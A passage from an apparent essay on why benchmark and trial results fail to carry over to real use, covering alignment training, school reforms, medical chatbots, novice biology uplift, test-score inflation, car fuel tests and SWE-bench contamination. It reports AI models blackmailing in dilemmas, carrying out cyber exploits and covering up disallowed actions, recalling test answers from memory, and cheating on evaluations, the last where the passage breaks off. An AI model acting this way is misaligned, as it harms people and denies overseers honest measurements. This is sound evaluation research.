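We can't tell from these scores whether the model had learned to behave well in general or only in stories of this type. Kutasov and colleagues therefore also ran a broader automated audit with situations unlike the training dilemmas. Training on the dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in this audit, and the model trained on advice did best overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them, though the two models also differ in other ways.

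The researchers argue that examples of good behaviour are often not enough and that a model also has to learn the reasons for it. They have good evidence that the quality of the reasoning matters. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. When the researchers left out this step, misbehaviour rose from about 1% to 19%. However, the larger set of dilemmas also contained reasoning about values, and the model trained on it still did worse in the broad audit than the one trained on advice. Reasons alone do not seem to have been enough, and it probably also mattered that the advice came from a setting so unlike the test.

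Other results in the same study suggest that variety helps. When the researchers added descriptions of tools to ordinary chat training, behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster, even though the tasks didn't require the tools. In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The benefits of training on constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

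OpenAI tried something similar with much less success. Its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes an experiment with three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. Between pre-training and post-training, OpenAI trained one version on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose the right action, another on the same number about AIs that choose the wrong one, and the third on neither set. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

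On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three versions ranked in the expected order. In more varied chat tests, the version trained on good examples and the version trained on bad ones mostly scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version that had read neither. In tests where the models acted as agents, the versions did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that documents about misbehaviour may make the issue more salient to a model, so that later training teaches it good behaviour more efficiently. The multiple-choice tests also measure only which action a model says it would choose, which can differ from what it does.

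The two companies' results conflict less than they appear to. Anthropic's later training included tasks that rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI left such tasks out to isolate the effect of the documents. The documents also differed, and OpenAI tried only one collection. OpenAI's versions clearly differed in only two chat tests. One tested for blackmail, and the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did better on it, so OpenAI would have reported a success if it had run only that test.

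A later OpenAI experiment, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models…*, was much more encouraging. The researchers rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and concern for human well-being in realistic conversations. Although these conversations made up a small share of its reinforcement learning, the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone improved results in other areas, including tests for deception, and training without health or science data improved results on health. The model also resisted prompts designed to make it behave badly, and further training on harmful data eroded its good traits less than it would have without the earlier training.

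That is good evidence that behaviour can spread across subjects. It is weaker evidence about any particular setting, because nine of the benchmarks did not improve and a developer could not have known in advance which nine. Lindsey (2026), writing at Anthropic seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and tried to cover up actions that were not allowed.

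Both accounts can be right. Training may improve behaviour in most settings and leave it almost unchanged in a few, and an average over many benchmarks will mostly reflect the improvement. To find the exceptions, developers have to test the model in settings unlike those it was trained on, and training on similar cases can spoil such a test. Training on dilemmas gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a blackmail rate near zero, but also made that rate a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues now think it is important to keep some tests very different from the training data, so that an improvement on them is evidence of a more general change.

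## Changes in the people and institutions around a system

A system can work the same way in use as it did under test and still give worse results, because the test covered only part of what the results depend on. A school reform needs teachers to carry it out and somebody to pay them on time. A medical chatbot needs a patient who describes the symptoms and acts on the answer. Testers often supply these themselves or leave them out, so they don't measure how well the system works with its actual users and the organisation that will run it.

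Some of the best measurements of this problem come from education, where governments roll out programmes that researchers have already tried on a small scale.

### Smaller classes in Tennessee and California

In the 1985–86 school year, Tennessee began Project STAR, an experiment that randomly assigned 11,600 pupils and their teachers to small classes of 13 to 17, regular classes of 22 to 25, or regular classes with a teacher's aide. The AFT, an American teachers' union, reports that the organisers invited every school in the state with pupils of the right age, but that only schools large enough to form a class of each kind could take part. Researchers could therefore compare every small class with a regular class in the same school.

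Krueger (1999), in *Experimental Estimates of Education Production Functions*, notes that the experiment didn't go entirely to plan, as about 10% of pupils moved between kinds of class in second and third grade, and many left. He still found a clear benefit from smaller classes. In kindergarten, having about seven fewer pupils in a class raised scores by 0.20 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), and the lead grew slightly in later years.

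Project STAR assigned teachers to classes at random, so the small classes had neither better nor worse teachers on average. This made the experiment a good test of class size, but it also meant the experiment could not show what happens to teaching when a whole state suddenly needs more teachers. Its 328 classes can hardly have changed the demand for teachers in Tennessee.

California's reform greatly increased the demand for teachers. In the summer of 1996 the state began to cut kindergarten through third-grade classes from about 30 pupils to 20, at a cost of more than a billion dollars a year. This created 25,000 teaching posts in two years. Schools filled many of them with people who had never taught or lacked full certification, and some experienced teachers left poor districts for new posts in richer ones.

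Jepsen and Rivkin (2009), in *Class Size Reduction and Student Achievement*, tried to separate the effect of smaller classes from the effect of new teachers. California held no statewide tests until 1997–98, so they had no scores from before the reform and instead compared grades and years within the same school. For example, third-grade classes in a school might shrink between two years while second-grade classes stayed the same size. If third-grade scores then rose more than second-grade scores, the smaller classes were a likely cause, because a new head teacher or a nearby factory closure would have affected both grades. They used statewide averages to remove the effect of changes such as a harder third-grade test.

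By this method, having ten fewer pupils in a class raised a school's average score by about 0.10 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.06 in reading. Having a first-year teacher rather than one with at least two years' experience lowered it by about 0.10 in mathematics and 0.07 in reading. So pupils who got both a smaller class and a first-year teacher gained roughly nothing on average.

In 1997, however, only about 12% of teachers in second to fourth grade were in their first year. Jepsen and Rivkin estimated that between 1995 and 1997 smaller classes added 0.126 standard deviations in mathematics across the state, and that having less experienced and fewer certified teachers took away only 0.010 of this. In schools where most pupils were poor and black or Hispanic, it took away 0.015 of a 0.114 gain. By 2001 the share of first-year teachers had fallen to about 6%, and most of the loss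 had gone. These published losses are much smaller than those in an earlier version of the study, *What is the Tradeoff Between Smaller Classes and Teacher Quality?*, which claimed that worse teaching partly or even fully cancelled the benefit in some schools with mainly black pupils.

Teacher inexperience doesn't explain why California gained 0.10 where Tennessee had gained 0.20, because the figure of 0.10 is the effect of class size after Jepsen and Rivkin had allowed for experience and certification. Something else must account for most of the difference. Jepsen and Rivkin suggest a shortage of classrooms and the mixed-grade classes that some schools formed to stay under the limit of 20. New teachers may also have been worse in ways that certification doesn't measure. Jepsen and Rivkin found no sign that teachers hired in the busiest hiring years in their data were worse, but hiring was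 heaviest before their data begin.

The two numbers are not really comparable. The states used different tests and started from different class sizes. The California figure is also in standard deviations of school averages, which vary less than individual pupils' scores, so the same gain looks bigger. California was also changing other school policies in the same years. We know that the reform changed who was teaching, and roughly how much having a first-year teacher lowered a class's scores, but we can't work out from the two states how much of a trial's benefit is lost when a government takes over.

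### One contract, two employers

A trial in Kenya got much closer to an answer because the researchers made the change of institution part of the experiment. The Kenyan government wanted to hire extra teachers on fixed-term contracts. These teachers cost far less than civil servants, and in theory they kept their jobs only if they taught well. In earlier trials in western Kenya and the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, pupils had learned more with such teachers.

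In *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) sorted 192 state primary schools from all eight provinces into groups of three similar schools. In each group, a random draw decided which school would get no extra teacher, which would get one through the Ministry of Education, and which through World Vision Kenya, the local branch of an international charity. The ministry and the charity offered the same contracts at the same time. The teachers started in June 2010, and in October 2011 one team of examiners tested pupils in all three kinds of school.

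The table gives the gain over schools without a contract teacher, in standard deviations of pupils' combined English and mathematics scores.

| Method of comparison | World Vision | Government | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores at the end only | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Adjusted for the school's earlier scores | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Change within each school over time | 0.18 | −0.02 | 0.20 |

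Bold and colleagues prefer the last two rows, in which World Vision's teachers helped and the government's made no difference. The result depends heavily on that choice. Before the programme began, pupils in the government's schools scored about 0.1 standard deviations higher than those in World Vision's schools. The two groups finished level, so the government's pupils had gained less. Adjusting for the head start is correct if it arose by chance, which seems likely because the researchers had collected the earlier scores before the draw, held the draw with coloured balls in front of the research team, and found no serious fault in the test data. Even so, the difference in the second row falls just short of the usual 5% standard of statistical significance, while the difference in the third row meets it.

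If we accept the adjustment, the Kenyan trial shows that the difference in learning came from the employer, and not from a poorer region or a harder exam. The two groups of schools had the same kind of contract, in the same country and years, with the same tests. Only the employer differed systematically, and it was assigned at random. The comparison between Tennessee and California could not isolate one cause in this way, because California's teachers, buildings and several other policies changed along with class size across the whole state, and there were no earlier scores to measure from.

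Bold and colleagues couldn't determine from the random draw which difference between the employers mattered, so they relied on correlations, which are weaker evidence. The quality of recruits doesn't seem to be the reason, since the government's teachers had somewhat more education. But the government paid salaries three months late on average, compared with two months for World Vision, and pupils gained less where the delays were longer. Monitoring visits were also somewhat rarer in the government's schools.

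Politics seems to have mattered most. In October 2010, the government hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide without waiting for the trial's results. The national teachers' union sued and called a strike, and in September 2011 the government agreed to give all 18,000 permanent jobs. The agreement didn't cover the teachers in the trial, but 38% of the government's trial teachers felt that the union had represented their interests, compared with 15% of World Vision's. A teacher who expects a permanent job has less reason to worry about contract renewal. The gap between the two employers was only about half as large where the government's trial teachers had no recorded contact with the union or with any of the 18,000.

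If that explanation is right, a small trial run by the ministry would not have been enough. The union would probably have ignored a few dozen contract teachers, who would have threatened nobody. It reacted to the size of the national programme, which no small trial can reproduce. Bold and colleagues could observe the reaction only because the government went ahead with the programme early.

The contract also varied within the trial, and some versions worked under the government. Schools under the government gained 0.53 standard deviations when the ministry hired the teacher centrally, paid the higher of two salaries, and the school's management committee was trained to supervise. Only four schools had that combination, so the figure is very uncertain. The national programme left out the training, and the version in the trial that most resembled it had a negative estimated effect that was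 too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The results apply to particular versions of the programme under a particular employer, so they don't show that contract teachers work in general or that governments can't employ them well.

### Medical advice from a chatbot

Tests of AI models usually leave out the user. A standard medical test gives the model a complete written case and marks its answer. In ordinary life, someone with a headache decides what to type, reads the reply and then decides what to do.

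Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much difference this makes. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could be relevant. The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine themselves in one or two of the scenarios, choose a response and name the conditions they had considered. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

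When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. They chose the right response about as often as people without a chatbot, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

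Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the user's first message left out important details. In seven of those, the user added more later, sometimes because the model asked. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, which is why doctors interview them. Some users also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and so got narrow answers. Across all the conversations, each model mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, compared with at least 90% when given the full text.

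The models made mistakes too. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

Users also lost some of the benefit of the models' correct suggestions because they had trouble telling them from the wrong ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

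The usual tests would not have predicted any of this. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 questions from a widely used medical exam benchmark, all about the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and found different scenarios hard. Their answers also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients either all chose the right response or all chose a wrong one.

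Trained users can also fail to make full use of a model's ability. Bean and colleagues cite two earlier studies. In one, radiologists read X-rays no better with AI help than without it. In the other, doctors with a language model made only slightly better diagnoses than doctors without one. In both studies the AI did better alone.

The trial also only approximates use. Its participants were not ill or frightened, and they read their symptoms from a written description. It took place in the autumn of 2024, with models that are now old. Newer models would no doubt score higher when tested alone, and a model that asks better questions could recover some of the missing details. Bean and colleagues thought it unclear whether people would get better results with newer models, or whether the gap between the models' scores alone and people's results with them would just widen.

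### Dividing the gap between model and user

Some of the fall from 95% to 34% might disappear with a better benchmark, and some might not. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) used data from the chatbot trial to estimate the size of each part in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*.

They distinguish two kinds of assumption behind a benchmark score. Task assumptions concern the conversation, such as that users write as doctors do or send everything in a single message. Testers can check these by collecting real conversations. Outcome assumptions concern what happens beyond the conversation, such as that the patient will accept the model's answer. To check these, testers need to find out what people did afterwards, because conversations alone are not enough.

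Raman and colleagues started from the benchmark result and dropped one assumption at a time.

| What they measured | Relevant condition named | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Model, with the doctors' full text | 95% | |
| Model, with a single message written by a user | 83% | 12 |
| Model, in a conversation with a user | 64% | 19 |
| User, after the conversation | 34% | 30 |

The two middle steps are the task assumptions, which account for 31 points of the gap. Raman and colleagues attribute the remaining 30 to outcome assumptions. They conclude that better benchmarks could close only about half of the gap, and that closing the rest requires experiments with people.

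The general point is better supported than the exact split. The 30 points are what remained after the earlier steps, so they include any error in those steps. The split also depends on the order of the steps, as Raman and colleagues acknowledge, though they note that swapping the two task assumptions would not change their total of 31 points. Moving the user's decision to the front would change that total. In their figures, users ended up with a relevant condition about 53% as often as the models did in conversation (34 ÷ 64). If the same ratio applied to a model working from the full text, the score would fall from 95% to about 50% at that step. The outcome assumptions would then account for about 45 points and the task assumptions for about 16.

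The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of what improving each part would achieve. If the models had named a relevant condition in every conversation and users had carried over the same proportion as before, about 53% of users would have named one. If users had carried over every correct suggestion from the existing models, 64% would have. In this example, improving only the model's medical knowledge can't raise the figure far beyond half, even if that knowledge were perfect, unless the improvement also makes the answers easier to use.

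An organisation can also measure the wrong outcome. Raman and colleagues describe a 2026 trial by Abaluck and others in which health workers used a language model to help decide which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. The model led the workers to reconsider their decisions, and they thought more highly of the notes it helped to write. But it did not make them any better at testing the patients who needed it. If the evaluators had asked only for the workers' opinions, they would have reported a success.

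### Novices in a laboratory

Performance lost between model and user makes a medical chatbot less useful, but it also provides some protection when a model could help someone do harm. A test without users may therefore overstate the danger. Language models do better than experts on several written biology tests, including one on practical problems in virology, which has raised concern that they could help untrained people make dangerous viruses.

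Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, who worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions. Everyone could search the internet, and a random half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The tasks stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that carried a gene for a fluorescent protein.

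Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models seem to have helped with some parts of the work, since 68.8% of the people who had them grew the cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The people with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62).

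Access to a model appears to help novices much more with biology tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that it raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. With a model, these novices often did about as well as the model alone, or better. So untrained users don't always waste most of what a model knows, as the people with medical scenarios did. The two biology studies used different tasks and participants, but the contrast suggests that much of the difficulty lay in the laboratory work itself.

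Hong and colleagues' records fit this reasonably well. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to learn how to handle cells by watching someone do it. But some of the failures did start with the models' answers. For the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models ordered their materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to order the right ones. A novice has little chance of spotting such a mistake, whereas the experts who write benchmark questions would probably notice it. Participants who used the models more were not measurably better at growing cells.

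This null result is limited evidence, even about the models in the trial. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The 95% confidence interval for the main measure runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the success rate without models. If the true rate without models is 6.6%, that interval puts the rate with them between about 1.6% and 17%. The trial makes a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices unlikely, but it does not rule out an effect large enough to matter.

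The trial is much weaker evidence about later models. Most of the work was done with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and far stronger ones have come out since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case, and mention that newer systems built for biology already make far fewer errors in analysing sequences. Wrong sequences were one of the obstacles in the trial, so removing them could raise the success rate by more than a small gain on a written test would suggest. People will also get more practice with models and better ways of showing the models what is on the bench.

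However, a better model doesn't improve anyone's manual skill, and the trial left out much of what a real attempt would involve. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and never asked anyone to join the steps into one continuous project. These obstacles will probably shrink at different rates, so scaling up the 2025 result by the improvement in benchmark scores won't give a reliable figure for a current model. That would require a new trial, and the models may change during that one too. OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models during the eight weeks of this trial, and the participants began using them partway through.

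## Scores that rise because the test is the target

A test that fairly samples a skill can stop doing so when people work on the score. Suppose a teacher wants to know how many of 10,000 common words a pupil can spell, and tests 50 of them at random. A pupil who can spell 6,000 will get about 30 right, so the score of 60% is a good estimate. The teacher then drills the pupil on those 50 words for a week and repeats the test. The score rises to 100%, but the pupil has learned only about 20 new words and can now spell 60.2% of the full list. The 50 words were chosen at random, but the pupil now spells them much better than the other 9,950.

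### General skill and test-specific gain

We can write a score as the sum of two parts:

*S* = *G* + *T*

*G* is general skill, which also helps on other tests and in use. *T* is whatever helps only on this test, such as remembering its answers or knowing how its questions are worded. When people have little reason to care about the score, *T* tends to be small, so differences in scores mostly reflect differences in *G*. Once people are rewarded for the score, they have a reason to raise whichever part is easier.

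Suppose a teacher has 100 hours to raise a class's score. Broad teaching for *h* hours adds 0.02√*h* standard deviations to *G*, and drilling the test's usual questions for *h* hours adds 0.04√*h* to *T*. Because of the square roots, each extra hour helps less than the one before. The score is highest when the last hour of each adds the same amount, which here means four hours of drill for every hour of teaching.

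| | Teaching only | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of teaching | 100 | 20 |
| Hours of drill | 0 | 80 |
| Gain in general skill | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Test-specific gain | 0 | 0.36 |
| Gain in score | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The score gain more than doubles, but the pupils learn less than half as much. If drill were half as effective as teaching instead of twice as effective, the same teacher would spend only 20 hours on it, and 80% of the gain would reflect real learning.

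This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when a government tries to use them for control. People now usually state the law more broadly, saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Donald Campbell, who coined the term "external validity", made much the same point about social statistics in the 1970s.

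The economists Holmström and Milgrom worked out a related result for employers in 1991. Neal (2013) explains in *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* that employers should expect paying people by a measure to work badly when workers can easily raise it in ways that the employer can't see and that don't improve their real performance. A school authority that sees test scores seldom sees how teachers use their class time.

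Neal argues that some of the features that make a school test reliable also make it easy to coach. To compare this year's pupils with last year's, testers need to know how hard the questions are, so they reuse some old questions or try out new ones beforehand. In many systems, 20% or more of the questions also appeared the year before, and testers are advised to make the repeated ones a miniature version of the whole test. Testers also favour question formats that have worked well in trials. These practices help when nobody has a stake in the results, but teachers who do have one can learn a lot about this year's test from last year's.

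A test can remain useful for some purposes even when people are coached for it. Applicants to American graduate schools spend time and money preparing for the Graduate Record Examination, and probably gain few lasting skills from it. But if stronger applicants learn the tricks at least as easily as weaker ones, the test can still rank them correctly. That is enough for a university choosing between applicants, but a government that wants to know if its schools have improved needs to measure the size of the gain.

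### Kentucky and Chicago

Researchers can estimate how much of a score gain is general by using an audit test, a second test of the same skill with no stakes attached. In the United States they often use the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). A sample of pupils in each state takes it, and teachers have little reason to prepare them for it.

Kentucky introduced a new state test in the early 1990s and judged its schools by the results. Between 1992 and 1994, fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test but fell slightly on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Daniel Koretz, a testing researcher at Harvard, told Education Week (2008) that the state gains were "bogus".

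Koretz and Sheila Barron had examined the state's results in RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998). In fourth-grade mathematics, scores rose by 0.61 standard deviations on the state test between 1992 and 1996, and by 0.17 on NAEP. The share of the gain that carried over was therefore

0.17 ÷ 0.61 ≈ 28%

If the NAEP gain measures the change in *G*, the other 0.44 standard deviations were test-specific.

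That last step is too strict. Two mathematics tests never cover exactly the same material, so even a real gain would carry over only partly. Koretz and Hamilton (2003), in *Teachers' Responses to High-Stakes Testing and the Validity of Gains*, accept this and conclude that a simple comparison of two tests is useful only when the disparity is very large. A share of 28% is hard to explain by differences in content alone, whereas a share of 80% would not be.

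Reading may have improved somewhat later. Kentucky's fourth-grade NAEP reading average rose from 211.6 in 1994 to 217.5 in 1998. However, Lauress Wise pointed out that the share of sampled pupils who were excluded also rose, from 3.9% to 8.9%. If most of them were weak readers, leaving them out would have raised the average without anyone reading better.

Chicago attached consequences to a test it had already used for years. From 1996–97, pupils in third, sixth and eighth grade had to reach a minimum score on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills or go to summer school, and those who failed again usually repeated the year. Schools where fewer than 15% of pupils met the national norm in reading went on probation, and their staff could lose their jobs. *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (Jacob, 2002) compared the scores that followed with predictions based on earlier trends and the pupils' backgrounds.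 By 2000, scores were about 0.30 standard deviations higher than predicted in mathematics and 0.20 higher in reading. Other large Midwestern cities had no such jump.

Chicago's pupils also took a state test that had no such consequences. Their scores on it were already rising before 1996, and Jacob found no comparable jump after the policy began. We can't calculate a share, as we can for Kentucky, because he measured the Iowa results against the spread of pupils' scores and the state results against the spread of school averages.

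He could, however, look at individual questions on the Iowa test. Between the mid-1990s and 1998, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on questions about basic mathematical skills and by 1.7 points on more complex ones. Pupils improved by 5.7 points at calculating with fractions and hardly at all on word problems with several steps. The Iowa test contained a lot of calculation, and calculation is fairly easy to teach.

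Reading gains were similar across question types but larger on later questions. Pupils improved by 3.6 points on the first fifth of the test and 6.7 on the last fifth, so they had probably begun to try harder towards the end. They left fewer questions blank, but Jacob calculated that guessing could explain at most 10 to 15% of the gains. Schools also placed more pupils in special education, where their scores often didn't count.

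The state test was an imperfect audit of the Iowa scores. Before 1996 it mattered more than the Iowa test because newspapers published its results, so some of its earlier rise may have come from preparation. Pupils may also have stopped trying on it once only the Iowa test mattered. Jacob points out in Education Next's *High Stakes in Chicago* that Chicago improved about equally on both tests over the whole decade. The conclusion that the policy raised only the Iowa scores assumes that the state scores would have kept rising at their earlier rate without it.

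### Is teaching to a good test good teaching?

Many teachers and officials would reply that a school should teach to the test if the test covers what pupils ought to learn. On this view, a gap between state test and NAEP results may just mean that the state and the national test-makers want pupils to learn different things. Jacob similarly argues that it is worth having more children in Chicago who can add fractions, even if they do no better on another test, as long as they understand what they are doing.

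Koretz argues, in a passage printed by Education Week, that even if every question on a test is on target, scores will inflate if teachers drop other material that people assume the score reflects. Kentucky's test was based on the state's own standards, yet it produced some of the worst inflation on record. Koretz attributes much of the problem to predictable tests, because teachers can prepare pupils narrowly only if they know roughly what will be tested. In *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores* (2005), he recommends redesigned tests, attainable targets, several measures instead of one, and more room for professional judgement.

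The Iowa results are evidence that Chicago's pupils got better at fractions, but much weaker evidence that they got better at mathematics overall. In the spelling example, drilling the 50 words would be excellent teaching if the pupil never needed any others.

Neal proposes one low-stakes test to track what pupils know and another, with unfamiliar questions and changing formats, to judge teachers. The second test couldn't measure progress from year to year, but it would only need to rank pupils on a single paper.

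Recent state tests seem to exaggerate progress much less than Kentucky's did. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) compared state results with NAEP between 2009 and 2024 and found that state tests overstated progress by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Kentucky's test overstated progress in fourth-grade mathematics by about 0.22 every two years. Coaching is only one possible cause of the more recent gap, since state tests and NAEP also differ in content.

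Their study also shows how noisy an audit test can be. NAEP typically tests about 1,750 pupils per state, grade and subject, and measurement error accounts for roughly half of the variation between states in two-year score changes. A state's own test, although biased, can sometimes estimate the true NAEP trend better than the observed NAEP result.

### Fuel consumption of European cars

Carmakers have had similar reasons to lower their cars' test results. European law limits the average carbon dioxide emissions of each maker's new cars, and many countries tax cars by their official emissions, which depend directly on how much fuel the cars burn in a laboratory test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, compared the official figures with fuel records from drivers and leasing companies. Cars sold in 2001 used about 8% more fuel on the road than in the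 test, and by the middle of the 2010s the gap had grown to about 40%.

Over the same period, the official emissions of an average new car fell from about 170 grams per kilometre to 120. Adding the two gaps to these figures gives a fall in on-road emissions from about 184 grams to 168. So only about a third of the official improvement carried over to the road, close to the share of Kentucky's mathematics gain that carried over to NAEP.

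Much of the growth came from choices that the test rules allowed. Before the laboratory test, engineers let a car coast on a track to measure its resistance to motion, then set the laboratory rollers to match. They could choose favourable tyres, a very smooth track and a car without heavy optional extras. The track test probably contributed most to the gap. In the laboratory, they could run the test near the top of the permitted range of 20 to 30°C, start with a fully charged battery so that the engine burned little fuel charging it, and declare a result up to 4% below the one they measured. None of this required the illegal software that some diesel cars used to detect an emissions test.

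Some real improvements also saved more fuel in the test than on the road. A system that switches off the engine when the car stops saves fuel in any city, but the car stood still for almost a quarter of the old test, which is a larger share of the time than many drivers spend stopped.

A new test, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure, replaced the old one for new cars between 2017 and 2018. It is longer and faster, and the car spends about half as large a share of it standing still. It also accounts for optional equipment and corrects for the battery's charge.

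New cars now carry meters that record how much fuel they use on the road. In 2024 the European Commission published the first results, for cars registered in 2021. Petrol cars used about 24% more fuel than their official figures and diesel cars about 18% more. Plug-in hybrids, which run on either a battery or an engine, emitted 3.5 times as much carbon dioxide as their official figures. According to the campaign group Transport & Environment, that ratio rose to nearly five for plug-in hybrids registered in 2023, mainly because the official figures had fallen.

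Under the new test, a plug-in hybrid's official fuel consumption still depends on an assumed share of electric driving. Suppose such a car burns 7 litres per 100 kilometres on its engine and none on its battery. If the assumed share is 80%, its official consumption is 1.4 litres. If its owner charges it less often and drives only 30% of the distance on electricity, it uses 4.9 litres, 3.5 times as much. A bigger battery raises the assumed electric share and so lowers the official figure, even if the owner never plugs the car in.

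### A coding benchmark that wore out

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 software problems from public Python projects. A model gets the code and a description of a fault, and has to write a repair that passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers had screened the problems, and AI companies widely used it to show progress. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks models' scores on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

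One reason was contamination. The problems and their solutions are public, so they can end up in models' training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some of the problems. Contamination can happen without anyone intending it, because a developer who collects public code will pick up the answers unless someone filters them out.

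The other reason was that many of the hidden tests were faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems that an earlier model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a function name that the description never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. That makes about 82 faulty problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) had estimated 5 to 10%, though it already rated the risk of contamination as high.

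The two faults make each other worse. A model that writes correct code but knows nothing about the hidden tests might score no more than about 84%, and the best published score had reached 80.9%. Near that limit, remembering the original solution becomes one of the few ways left to gain points. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a setting that the description did not call for, and in its written reasoning the model recalled that setting from a later version of the software. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had risen in the previous six months. The model may not have solved all of them from memory, but a rise of that size is no longer good evidence of better programming.

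Choosing between models by their scores can also inflate the winner's score, even without contamination. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on 500 problems, and each version would solve 80% of such problems on average, so their scores differ only by luck. The standard error of each score is about 1.8 points, so the best of the 20 will score about 83% on average. On 500 new problems, that version will probably score about 80%.

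METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran something close to an audit test for *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It asked four people who maintain three of the projects to judge repairs that had passed the automatic tests. They would have rejected about half, so passing the benchmark didn't mean that a project would use the repair. The models had no chance to respond to comments and improve their work, as a human programmer would, so the result doesn't show that they couldn't have produced acceptable repairs.

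OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, in which it had found less contamination, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 without naming another benchmark. *The SWE-bench Reliability Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that an automated review had flagged 27.4% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks as broken, and five engineers had flagged 34.1%.

### Models that cheat during a test

A contaminated model has seen the answers before the test, but a model that can use tools may also find a shortcut during the test. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that models had cheated on its cybersecurity tests without being told to. In these tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as breaking the rules of a task or going outside its scope to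 reach the goal by a shortcut.

All five models tried to cheat. The rates below, from The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, are shares of 475 runs for each model.

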